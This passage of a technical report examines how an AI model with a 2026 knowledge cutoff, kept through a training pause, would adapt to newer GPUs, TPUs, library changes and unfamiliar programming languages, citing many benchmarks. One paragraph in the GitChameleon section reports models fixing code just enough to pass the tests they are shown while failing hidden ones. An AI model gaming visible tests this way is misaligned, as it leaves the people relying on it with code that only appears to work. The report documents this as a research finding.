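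The move to Rubin changes less. *NVIDIA Rubin*, a reference page for the Triton kernel language, still lists tcgen05 and its special memory, and adds instructions that handle four 8-bit or 4-bit numbers at once. Rubin's Tensor Cores also take in twice as much data per step along one side of the matrices. In an example from Nvidia, a multiplication that needs four passes through a loop on Blackwell needs two on Rubin, so programmers would have to retune their loops but not start again. Rubin has chip-specific instructions too. An August 2026 change to the open-source LLVM compiler project by Durgadoss R adds one new type of matrix instruction under a family label and another under a label for Rubin alone.

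Triton's page for Rubin also lists mma_v2, which uses the older Ampere-style matrix instructions. A simple matrix kernel from 2020 can therefore still run on a chip from 2026. The fastest Hopper kernels from 2022 cannot, because programmers fitted them more closely to one chip.

Old code that still runs on a new chip may be slow. In 2026 Nvidia rewrote the library function that computes running totals over long lists to use Blackwell's hardware for moving data. Its best result rose from around 50% of the available memory bandwidth to 92%. CUDA had supported Blackwell since at least May 2025, so for about a year Nvidia's customers were probably using a function that gave correct answers at about half the possible speed.

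Nvidia is trying to spare programmers some of this work. Tom's Hardware reports that Tensor Cores differ so much between generations that tuning at the lowest level has become impractical. In December 2025, CUDA 13.1 introduced a style of programming in which programmers describe operations on whole blocks of numbers and the compiler chooses the instructions. Nvidia says that such code will be compatible with future GPUs. If that proves true, later generations will make less kernel knowledge obsolete than Hopper and Blackwell did. The training data of a model retained from 2026 would cover only the first months of the new style.

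### Number formats, links and racks

Nvidia's chips have also moved to number formats with fewer bits. Hopper's Tensor Cores added 8-bit floating-point numbers to the 16-bit ones that Ampere already used, and Blackwell's added 4-bit ones. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores scaling factors alongside the numbers. Programmers have to know the layout the chip requires for those factors. Researchers also have to find out which parts of training still work with so little precision, so the hardware change affects training methods too.

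New formats bring new bugs. The release notes for Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* describe a bug in cuBLAS, the company's matrix library, that could give wrong results for NVFP4 matrices on Rubin and on a late Blackwell chip called the B300. Nvidia introduced the bug in CUDA 13.3 and has fixed it. A second bug, which was still unfixed, could give wrong answers on Blackwell and Rubin when multiplying many groups of matrices at once. Compiling and timing the code would not reveal such bugs, so the team would have to compare results with a slower, trusted calculation and give the model the current release notes.

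The links between chips have changed as well. NVLink, which connects GPUs within a rack, is in its sixth generation and gives each Rubin GPU 3,600 GB per second. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs, the third generation of that rack design. Rubin's GPUs can track incoming data with a feature called counted writes, which removes some of the extra messages GPUs used to exchange to stay synchronized. CUDA 13.4 also has a new way of addressing memory on other GPUs. Nvidia says only people who write communication libraries should need it, and most other programmers should use an existing library such as NCCL. A model that can call NCCL could remain useful for several generations, but it would need information about the new hardware to write a replacement for NCCL.

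### When companies drop old chips

A knowledge cutoff can also mislead a team that keeps its old chips. CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, can no longer compile programs for the Maxwell (2014), Pascal (2016) and Volta (2017) designs. According to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, existing programs will still run, but only with a driver series that the company will support until mid-2028. To build new programs, owners have to stay on CUDA 12.9.

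Other projects follow Nvidia in dropping old chips. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that PyTorch had to drop Volta from the CUDA 12.8 build because Nvidia's library of neural-network functions had dropped it. PyTorch kept a separate CUDA 12.6 build for older chips. Since July 2026, the Rust programming language has no longer been able to produce GPU code for chips older than Volta, a change that Kjeka (2026) announced in *Raising the baseline for the nvptx64-nvidia-cuda target*. A model that learned in 2024 that PyTorch runs on Volta would still be right, but only about the CUDA 12.6 build.

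These three designs lost full support 8 to 11 years after they came out. At that pace, chips from 2026 would keep full support for at least 8 years, until 2034 or later, which is longer than the five- or six-year pauses in the earlier examples. In a pause that stopped production of new chips, Nvidia would have even less reason to stop supporting the old ones.

### Running an old model on a new chip

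A retained model should still be usable if its original chips wear out. Its weights are a file of numbers, and a comparatively short program defines the order in which to multiply and add them. Neither depends on a particular chip the way a fast kernel does.

Engineers would first check whether the new chip supports the model's number format. If the chip no longer supported 4-bit numbers, they could store the same values as 16-bit numbers, which would take about four times as much memory. Converting 16-bit numbers to 4-bit would mean rounding them, which could change the model's answers.

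They would then need software. On an Nvidia chip, the old program might run unchanged if every kernel came with ordinary PTX or had an alternative for other chips. Nvidia says that CUTLASS, its collection of fast matrix code, includes such alternatives. Usually, engineers would do better to rewrite the model's structure in a current framework and use kernels from the chip company's libraries. For a TPU, they would recompile the model with XLA. If an unusual model contained an operation that no library covers, someone would have to write a new kernel for it.

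The engineers would also divide the model among the chips. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 1,000 GB, so it would need at least four Rubin GPUs (up to 288 GB of memory each) or five Ironwood chips (about 206 GB each), before counting working memory. Finally, they would give the old and new systems the same questions. The outputs would differ slightly, because chips round and add numbers in different orders, so the engineers would have to decide how much difference to accept.

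Moving an old model to new chips takes much less work than setting up a training run, because running a model requires no backward pass and may need only a handful of chips. If a pause stopped only training, chip companies would probably have the software ready on the day they released a new chip, so those who own the weights would have little to do. This judgement is based on the compatibility rules, since nobody has published a record of moving a large language model across five or six years of hardware changes.

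Moving a model to a new chip would make it run faster, but the model would not learn anything about that chip. The team could run the model on old chips while writing code for the new ones, so the model could start helping before anyone had mastered the new hardware.

### How much each generation makes obsolete

The changes are easier to compare by layer:

| Layer | What lasted | What needed retuning | What engineers had to rewrite |
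|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Calculating corrections to the weights and combining them across chips | Which steps use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers | Little |
| Framework | PyTorch on Nvidia chips | Choice of build for each chip | Google's models, after the move from TensorFlow to JAX |
| Compiler | XLA for TPUs, CUDA for GPUs | Compiler settings | The part that produces code for each new chip |
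| Kernels | Working in blocks and moving as little data as possible | Block sizes, group sizes, loops | The fastest matrix kernels, for Hopper and again for Blackwell |
| Instruction set | Ordinary PTX | Little | TPU binaries, Hopper's matrix instructions |
| Interconnect | Patterns of exchange and calls to NCCL | How to divide a model among the chips | Parts of the communication libraries |
| Cluster operation | Saving copies of the weights and restarting from them | Number of spare machines | Job scheduling, after Google added optical switches |

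Chip companies do most of the rewriting in the compiler and communication rows. A team restarting training could use the rewritten software without understanding it, as long as the team bought its chips from a company that still supplied it.

Retuning is tedious but depends less on prior knowledge, because software can try many settings and keep the fastest. CUDA 13.3 includes a tool that does this for compiler settings, and Nvidia claims it speeds up matrix and attention kernels by up to 15%. The retained model would mainly choose sensible settings to try.

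The biggest loss is in hand-written matrix kernels for Nvidia's chips. Two of the three generation changes since Ampere brought a new set of matrix instructions. If that rate continued, five more generations would bring roughly three new sets. The losses don't simply add up, though, because the team would only need to learn the latest set.

Missing several generations could still make the manual harder to follow. Nvidia's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* begins with advice that would apply to almost any GPU, such as moving less data between the GPU and the rest of the computer. It then presents Blackwell's features as improvements over Hopper. A 2032 manual may likewise be written for readers who know the 2031 chip. The team might have to give a 2026 model the manuals for all the generations in between, which is little work if someone has kept them.

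### Why future chips could change more

These estimates come from two successful product lines, and both companies had reasons to avoid sudden changes. Nvidia's customers own a great deal of CUDA code, and Google has its own models to run. Many other designs did less well or never had time to build a record. Investors put $1.5 billion into 45 chip startups in the 18 months after Google announced its first TPU. If a company stops making its chips, almost everything a model learned about the software for them becomes useless at once.

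Jouppi and colleagues identify six features that other training accelerators have come to share with the TPU, including a special unit for matrix multiplication and fast memory stacked next to the processor. But they note that designers still disagree about how many processors an accelerator should have, with examples from 2 to 1,472. A team that changed suppliers during the pause could face a bigger change than it would between any two generations of TPU.

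The pause itself might change chip designs. If companies could sell chips only for inference, they would stop spending money and chip area on features that help training. Rubin already favors inference, with five times Blackwell's speed for inference but 3.5 times its speed for training. After five years without training customers, a chip company might no longer sell links between chips that are fast enough for a large training run, even if its block diagram looked much the same as in 2026.

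## Tests of models on software released after their cutoff

Several research groups have measured how often outdated knowledge of a software library leads a model to write code that fails, and how much documentation and error messages help. Most used libraries for Python, which engineers usually use to write training code. Their results therefore apply mainly to the framework layer of a training system, and much less to kernels or interconnects.

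Early results were poor. *VersiCode* (2024) found that GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 had significant difficulty writing code for a particular version of a library. In *GitChameleon* (2024), a set of 116 similar tasks, the best open-weight model solved about 31% on its first attempt. Newer models score much higher, although on different tasks.

### Functions that changed and functions that didn't

Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models on 29 versions of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy). They call a function stable if it was the same in every version they covered, and evolving if its developers added it, removed it or changed its arguments. Both kinds come from the same releases, and the models answer the same kinds of question about each. If a model does worse only on the evolving functions, the cause is probably the change rather than the general difficulty of the library.

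The models had to fill in missing calls in code from public GitHub projects, name functions from descriptions, and write out functions' arguments from memory. They had a single attempt and no tools. These are some of the average scores, out of 100:

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
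| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The gap was wider for newer releases. On PyTorch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.6 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones in the oldest release, and 11.5 points lower in the newest. GPT-5.1's gap grew from 7.5 to 24.8 points. When GPT-5.1 had to list the arguments of PyTorch functions that had changed, 12% of its answers matched a different version and another 26% matched no version the researchers examined. For GPT-5.5, both figures were about 6%.

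The knowledge cutoff explains only part of this. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all had the gap, even though their training data extended past the release of every version in the test. For models whose cutoff fell between the first and last releases, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it.

The drop of 8.3 points on software the models had never seen is an average, and they probably did much worse on the functions that changed after the cutoff. A function counts as evolving if it changed at any point in the period covered, so the average also includes many functions that would have been the same in the last release before the cutoff and the first one after it.

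### Why old usage persists

Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code using each version had accumulated by the time of training. When a new version comes out, almost all public code still uses the old one, and the balance takes years to shift. Old text can outweigh new text, as Cheng and colleagues found with Wikipedia articles. Even if a model's training data includes the new release, it may contain thousands of examples of the old form of a call and only a few of the new form.

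*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor to the 2024 test, includes an example from Seaborn, a library for drawing charts. People used to set the smoothness of one type of chart with the argument bw, but version 0.13.0 requires bw_method and bw_adjust. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to write code for version 0.13.0, it used bw. Language models learn to predict likely text, so they tend to write bw if most of the training examples use it. Naming the version doesn't help much, perhaps because few of those examples are labelled with the version they were written for.

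Models also seem to choose old versions when they can pick any. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to state which version of each library their code needed. The models' choices clustered around popular releases 9 to 31 months older than their cutoffs. A retained model with training data up to June 2026 would, if it did the same, pick library versions from between late 2023 and late 2025 by default.

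Letting a model reason before answering helps only a little. GPT-5.1's scores rose when Cipollone and colleagues did this, but the gap between its scores on stable and evolving functions still grew from 5.2 points in the oldest PyTorch release to 21.7 in the newest. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch questions, and it never used the tool. However, the instructions told the model to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching.

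### Putting the new documentation in the prompt

The documentation that raised scores in *LibEvoBench* described the missing function, with its name and arguments removed. It helped a model work out which function the programmer wanted, but it contained no information about new arguments.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) did supply the new arguments in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They collected 270 changes from versions of Python libraries released after December 2023, and tested 11 models trained on earlier data. Each prompt described a change and asked for a short program that used the updated function. Some prompts included the function's full documentation. Others included both the documentation and an instruction to reason step by step and then check the draft against it. The researchers ran each program with the version of the library that introduced the change.

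GPT-4o mini was the strongest model they tested. The table shows how many of its programs made use of the update and ran without an error:

| Type of change | Tasks | Description only | With documentation | With documentation and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old function replaced by another | 45 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Existing function modified | 128 | 94 | 87 | 96 |
| New function added | 97 | 34 | 68 | 79 |
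| All | 270 | 153 | 195 | 215 |

Documentation doubled the number of successes with new functions, which the model could not have known about. It didn't help with modified functions, possibly because the short description already contained everything the model needed. CodeLlama 13B, a weaker model, did much worse on modified functions when it had the documentation, with 17 successes instead of 44. Its successes rose to 77 when it checked its own draft.

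Ashik and colleagues think modified functions are hard because a small change to a familiar function conflicts most strongly with what a model has learned. What a model has learned can also interfere with its use of new functions. For example, NumPy 2.0 introduced unique_values, which resembles an older function called unique. GPT-4o mini had the documentation for unique_values and instructions to check its work, but it still called unique and used unique_values as a variable name.

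It is possible to estimate how often this happens. With documentation and self-checking, the 11 models wrote 2,970 programs, of which 976 failed. The failures break down roughly as follows:

| What went wrong | Programs | Share of all 2,970 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the outdated function, alone or together with the new one | 56 | 2% |
| Left out the update entirely | 82 | 3% |
| Ignored the update in some other way, such as inventing a function | 57 | 2% |
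| Tried the update but passed the wrong arguments | 208 | 7% |
| Tried the update but failed for another reason | 573 | 19% |

Only the first row is clearly a case of old habit, but some of the omissions and wrong arguments probably are too, so habit may have caused anywhere from 2% to about 12% of the programs to fail. These numbers are approximate because the researchers had another model, GPT-5 mini, sort the failures. It agreed with their own judgement in 45 of the 50 cases they checked.

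Ordinary programming mistakes seem to have been at least as big a problem as the persistence of outdated patterns, which the paper emphasises. Among programs that tried to use the update and crashed, nearly half crashed because of syntax errors and other faults unrelated to it. The open models in the study have between 1.3 billion and 34 billion parameters, and all 11 models have cutoffs in 2023 or earlier. A frontier model from 2026 would make far fewer ordinary mistakes, though it might still use outdated patterns at times.

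There are two other reasons for caution. The success rates may be too high, because a program that runs without an error can still give the wrong answer. And only 38 of the 270 changes were in AI frameworks (25 in JAX, 12 in Keras and one in PyTorch), while 118 were in SciPy, a library for scientific calculations.

*NovelAPIBench* (2026) tested six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on recent library functions. Examples of a function in use helped all six more than surface information about it did. A team with a new chip should therefore probably give its model working sample programs as well as the reference manual. Training a model on the tested function also helped more than training it on other functions, so general practice with unfamiliar libraries may not be a good substitute for material about the right one.

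### Letting the model run its code

Misra and colleagues wrote 328 tasks that each name a version of a Python library, and they checked every answer with hidden tests. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, and most fall within the models' training data. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can pick the right version from several it has seen, which is easier in principle than using one it has never seen. Still, the best models of mid-2025 solved only 48% to 51% of the tasks on the first attempt.

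The researchers then tried several kinds of help. When a model failed a task, they showed it the error from a separate, visible test and let it try again. They also built a search system that added as many as three pages of documentation to the prompt.

| Model | First attempt | With an error message and a second attempt | One attempt with retrieved documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
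| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 67.1% | 54.3% |

Error messages helped all four models more than documentation did. But the search system found only about half of the relevant pages, so the last column partly measures the quality of the search. A team working with one new chip could give its model the right manual directly.

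Newer models may also be better at using error messages. In the original *GitChameleon*, an error message raised the first-attempt score by about 5 points on average. In the 2025 version, the models gained 11 to 34 points. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

Running code also helped agents that could search the web. With DuckDuckGo search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 42% of the tasks when it couldn't run its code and 55% when it could. GPT-4o went from 24% to 33%. Without running code, both scored below the roughly 50% that the best models reached with no tools, so a search tool doesn't always help.

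Models can also fix a program just enough to pass the tests they are shown. GPT-4.1 passed almost equal shares of the visible and hidden tests on its first attempt, but after its second it passed 77% of the visible tests and only 63% of the hidden ones. A team that relied on a retained model to repair code would need more thorough tests than the ones it showed the model.

Misra and colleagues didn't test any people, so it is hard to know how bad a score of 50% is. A programmer writing code for a specific old version from memory would probably make many mistakes too.

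Some programming languages give more useful feedback than others. Python usually reports a wrong argument only when the program reaches that line, while Rust's strict compiler rejects many errors before the program starts. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) checked Rust code while a model was still writing it. Their software fills the gaps in a half-written program with placeholders, compiles the result, and sends any error back to the model. The model can then correct a mistake before writing more code that depends on it.

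They tried this with seven models on two kinds of task, one of which used recently updated libraries. In most combinations of model and task, the early feedback led to fewer compiler errors and more correct programs than feedback on the finished file. CUDA code is also compiled, but slowness alone doesn't cause a compiler error.

### How small changes add up

Suppose developers break 2% of the functions in a library each year, and a program calls 20 different functions from it. Each function has a 98% chance of still working after a year. Over five years there are 20 × 5 = 100 chances for the program to break, so the probability that it still runs unchanged is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The same probability would apply to a program that a retained model writes from memory, if everything it learned about the library was correct five years earlier.

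The 2% is an assumption. Cipollone and colleagues come closest to measuring the actual rate. In the versions they covered, the arguments changed at least once for 23% of PyTorch's functions, 22% of SciPy's and 16% of NumPy's. If those versions span about five years, that is 3% to 5% a year. But many of these changes only add an optional argument, so old calls still work. On the other hand, the counts leave out functions that developers removed or that behave differently with the same arguments. A yearly rate of 2% therefore seems plausible, but the true rate could easily be half or double that.

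| Functions broken each year | Chance that a program with 20 calls still runs after five years | Average number of broken calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 2% | 13% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 4.5 |

The last column is more relevant to a restart. At 2% a year, the program will probably fail, but on average only two of its 20 calls will need fixing. A model given the error messages and the current documentation might fix them in a few minutes.

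In a larger program with 1,000 different calls, about 96 would break. If nine out of ten of those produced an error, the team could find them one by one. The remaining ten or so would run but behave slightly differently than before, and such mistakes can be expensive in a training run.

The calculation also assumes that every function is equally likely to break and that breaks are independent, but neither is true. Developers often change a group of related functions in one release, so some programs have many broken calls and others have none. This makes the chance that a program has no broken calls higher than 13%, although the average number of broken calls stays the same.

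Popular functions also seem to change less. Stable functions outnumbered evolving ones by almost six to one among the PyTorch functions that Cipollone and colleagues took from real projects, but the numbers were about equal among those they took from the library's documentation. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) notes that the standard library that comes with Python is much more stable than libraries from other developers. A model's knowledge of basic Python should therefore stay accurate much longer than its knowledge of a young framework.

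### From a gap of months to a gap of years

None of these tests covers a gap close to the length of a long pause. The changes in the study by Ashik and colleagues came less than two years after the models' cutoffs, and *GitChameleon 2.0* mostly uses versions that were already in the models' training data. Applying the results to a gap of five or six years requires assuming that software keeps changing in the same way, one function at a time.

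Over longer periods, developers sometimes replace a whole framework, as Google did when it moved from TensorFlow to JAX. Almost every call in a program then becomes outdated at once, and the calculation above would be far too optimistic. Entirely new names may partly offset this, because they make a model less likely to fall back on outdated usage. In the tests with GPT-4o mini, documentation helped most with new functions. Other experiments address whether this carries over to a whole unfamiliar language.

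A team might avoid much of the problem by installing old software. Cipollone and colleagues found that many of the software versions specified in real projects were several years old. In 2033, a team could install the 2026 version of NumPy, which a model from 2026 could use. This works well for libraries that have little to do with the accelerator. However, a 2026 version of PyTorch would not support the special features of a chip from 2032, so the team would need current software where speed matters most.

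The pause might also slow changes to software libraries. If models with a 2026 cutoff were still writing much of the world's code in 2031, library developers would have a strong reason to keep the 2026 functions working, since removing them would break many new programs. This is speculation, but developers already keep old functions working for human programmers, who are often slow to switch.

The tests' restrictions make the models look worse than they would be in practice. *LibEvoBench* uses the most recent models but mostly tests their memory. Ashik and colleagues provide the new documentation, but they use weak models and never show them an error message. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues come closer to working conditions by using frontier models, recent library changes and a compiler.

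But testing on Python libraries probably makes the models look better than they would on the low-level libraries for a new accelerator. NumPy and PyTorch have millions of users, good documentation and a long history in the training data, and most of their functions stay the same between releases. Low-level accelerator libraries have few users and little public code, and a new generation of chips may completely change the most important instructions. A model that copes well with a renamed argument in SciPy could still have serious trouble with those new instructions.

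## Tests of models on programming languages they hardly know

A chip company might release an accelerator with an entirely new kernel language during a pause. A retained model would have no older version of that language to draw on, so tests on renamed Python functions say little about how well it would use the new one. Tests on obscure or very recent programming languages are more informative, because the models can program well but have seen hardly any code in the language they have to use.

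Scores in these tests range from 0% to almost 100%. Models do very badly from memory, usually somewhat better with documentation, and much better when they can also run their code.

### Writing from memory

Physicists use a language called FORM to simplify algebraic expressions with millions of terms. It dates from 1984, but AI training data probably contains very little of it. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, gave open-weight models one attempt at each task in several sets. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of the 100 tasks in Instruct-100. But on Open-32, a set of 32 multi-step tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9%, GLM-5.2 40.6% and DeepSeek-V4 Flash 37.5%.

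GLM-5.2, one of the models tested, graded all the Open-32 answers against a checklist, so those scores could have been too generous. Chargeishvili therefore used FORM to check the 22 tasks that have a single correct result. GLM-5.3 solved 7 of them, GLM-5.2 solved 8 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 9, so the models did know some FORM.

Chargeishvili attributes the contrast to the kind of task. Open-32 problems are self-contained and resemble ordinary symbolic programming; ten of them ask for a polynomial of the model's own choosing. Instruct-100 depends more on features peculiar to FORM, such as its rules for tensors. This difference would explain a low score on Instruct-100 better than a score of zero, because a model that can write correct FORM for a third of Open-32 should get at least a few Instruct-100 programs to run. The wording of the prompts may therefore have mattered too.

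Gleam, which reached version 1 in March 2024, and MoonBit, which reached beta in June 2025, are general-purpose languages with very little public code. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) translated 227 hard programming problems into both languages and tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models. The models solved 70% to 89% of the problems in Python but at most 1.1% in Gleam or MoonBit. Most of the failures were syntax errors.

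On two easier sets, the same models solved between 5% and 20% of the problems. Some of those problems need almost no knowledge of the language. For instance, the line that computes the volume of a cube is the same in MoonBit as in Java.

### Adding documentation

Chargeishvili then put the first 6,000 characters of a FORM syntax guide, about two pages, in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed with this help:

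| Model | 664 exact calculations: correct | Instruct-100: program ran | Instruct-100: correct | Tutorial tasks: program ran | Tutorial tasks: correct | Open-32: passed checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 67.8 | 65.0 | 5.6 | 54.5 | 19.5 | 65.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.5 | 55.0 | 5.6 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 62.3 | 48.0 | 3.4 | 25.0 | 14.6 | 53.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.6 | 39.0 | 3.4 | 20.5 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
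| Gemma 4 | 47.6 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 15.6 |

GLM-5.3 wrote no valid programs on Instruct-100 without documentation and 65 when given two pages of it. Far fewer gave the expected result, but many of the instructions are vague, so a sensible program can fail the check. On the tutorial tasks, which are a fairer test, GLM-5.3 wrote 24 programs that ran, but only 8 gave the right answer.

One published example shows how a FORM program can run and still be wrong. A model had to add up the first five powers of x in a loop. Its program added one power on each pass, which would work in most languages. But in FORM, each pass replaces the previous total unless the program contains a .sort command, so the program printed only x⁵.

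Documentation helped less with Gleam and MoonBit. When Giagnorio and colleagues used a search system to add relevant passages to the prompt, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B's score on the hard problems rose from 0.4% to 0.9% in Gleam and from 0.9% to 7.1% in MoonBit. They also wrote a short manual covering everything the test problems required, and with it the model solved 1.8% in Gleam and 6.6% in MoonBit. The manual put the missing information in the prompt, so the model must have had trouble applying it.

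### Letting the model run its code

The Gleam and MoonBit models never received compiler errors, although a compiler would have caught most of their mistakes. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a model that could both read the manual and try out code. They used Cangjie, a language Huawei released in June 2024, and built an agent with up to 15 turns per problem. It could browse the manual's table of contents, open a section, search by meaning, look up a type, run code, or submit a solution to a set of visible tests. Hidden tests decided the final score.

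The table compares this agent with the same models writing from memory and with a system that searched the documentation up to five times but ran no code. The figures are the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Writing programs: memory | Writing programs: search | Writing programs: agent | Translating from Java: memory | Translating from Java: search | Translating from Java: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
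| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2 | 47.1 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7 | 52.9 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 72.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 65.8 | 81.9 | 33.9 | 57.6 | 76.4 |

A model fine-tuned on Cangjie for writing programs scored 34.8%, and another fine-tuned for translation scored 61.2%, both below all three agents. But each has only about 7 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence against fine-tuning.

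When Shen and colleagues stopped the Qwen3-Max agent from running or testing code, its score for writing programs fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, about the same as the score with repeated searching. It fell just as far when they removed the search tool instead. The agent needed the documentation to form a guess and the compiler to check it.

The models also did much better when they started from existing Cangjie code. DeepSeek-V3.2 could write only 3% of the programs from memory, but it repaired 56% of the faulty programs it was shown. This is another reason to give a model the chip manufacturer's working samples. Shen and colleagues caution that their method depends on well-organised documentation and informative error messages, which a new accelerator might not have.

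The effect is even bigger in deliberately awkward languages. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 short problems, such as sorting numbers. The best models solved all of them in Python. With documentation but no chance to run code, GPT-5.4 solved at most 2.5% in any of five obscure languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. With up to five rounds of feedback, GPT-5.4's best score was 11.2%.

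In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave GPT-5.4 a workspace where it could keep files and run code without limit, and three chances to submit each answer. It solved between 98.8% and 100% of the same problems in four of those languages. Part of the gain may have come from no longer being limited to a single reply. For example, programs in Whitespace, one of the four languages, consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, which are much easier to produce with a script than to type into an answer.

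The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing Brainfuck directly. The Python had named variables and reusable parts, and the agents corrected it rather than the Brainfuck. When Sharma and colleagues banned this approach, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64. A retained model could use the same approach on a new chip by writing a small program that generates kernels.

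Weaker models can also use this kind of work done by stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice about generating code. When the researchers gave it a library of generator parts, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's work, it solved 64. The weaker Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7.

These results probably make adaptation look easier than it would be on a real accelerator. The test programs only have to give the right answer, but a kernel also has to be fast. Its author may also need hundreds of pages of documentation, while a Brainfuck manual fits on a page.

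### Training on the new language

For Gleam and MoonBit, further training worked much better than documentation in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of hard problems that versions of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved:

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Five example programs in the prompt | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Purpose-written manual in the prompt | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning on functions paired with descriptions | 3.0 | 10.9 |
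| Further training of the base model on all available code and documentation | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| The same, plus transferred instruction-following | 26.1 | 32.6 |

The last method needs both the original base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the finished model, which also follows instructions. Giagnorio and colleagues trained the base model on the new language. They then subtracted the original base weights from the finished model's weights and added the difference to their newly trained model. A team could use this method after a pause only if someone had kept both original models.

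Five passes over the 28.3 million tokens of Gleam text take only about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, far below the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would require approval. Getting enough text would be harder. The Gleam text came from more than 2,000 public code repositories, and nobody would have published that much training code for a chip that was new at the restart.

A retained model might be able to write the missing examples. Chargeishvili had DeepSeek-V4 Flash produce about 10,000 FORM programs, discarded those that failed to run or gave trivial results, and used another model to check the rest against their instructions. The final training set had 4,633 examples, including tutorial programs and questions about the language. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on them took 35 minutes on one Nvidia A100.

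That small model got 97.7% of the 664 exact calculations right without documentation, while the best of the much larger models got 75.5% with documentation. On the tutorial tasks it scored only 14.6%, no better than several of the larger models. Chargeishvili built both the model and the tests, and acknowledges that the model may have picked up habits shared by its training examples and the Instruct-100 answers. The model seems to have learned to write routine FORM code very well without becoming an expert in the language.

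### When familiar symbols change meaning

A new language can also be hard because it looks familiar. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested this with a small version of C. They gave 11 models the language's complete formal rules and asked them to work out the final value of every variable in a program. In one variant, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so a plus sign meant subtraction and "less than" meant "greater than". In another, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the usual symbols, and the rules gave their meanings.

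These are some of the results on 162 short programs, as percentages of programs with every final value correct:

| Model | Normal rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 |

All of these models except Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse with swapped meanings than with new symbols. In a separate test, most of the models matched the formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could interpret the notation.

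The likely reason is that a plus sign already has a strong learned meaning. The model has to ignore that meaning every time the sign appears, and one failure makes the answer wrong. An unfamiliar letter has no competing meaning, so the model has to look up its definition. If a model failed on 1% of steps, it would finish a 20-step program without error about 82% of the time, but a 180-step program only about 16% of the time.

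Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with longer programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% under the normal rules, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped meanings.

The test is harsher than real engineering in one respect, because the models had to work through the programs without running them. A programmer who confused plus with minus would usually discover the mistake on the first test run. Old habits are more dangerous when they cause mistakes that show up only in rare cases.

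### Which kind of change a new chip brings

New chip generations mostly resemble the variant with new symbols. Blackwell's matrix instructions, for example, have a new name, tcgen05. A chip company also has little reason to give an existing instruction the opposite meaning. A retained model would have to learn the new instructions, but their names would at least show that they were new.

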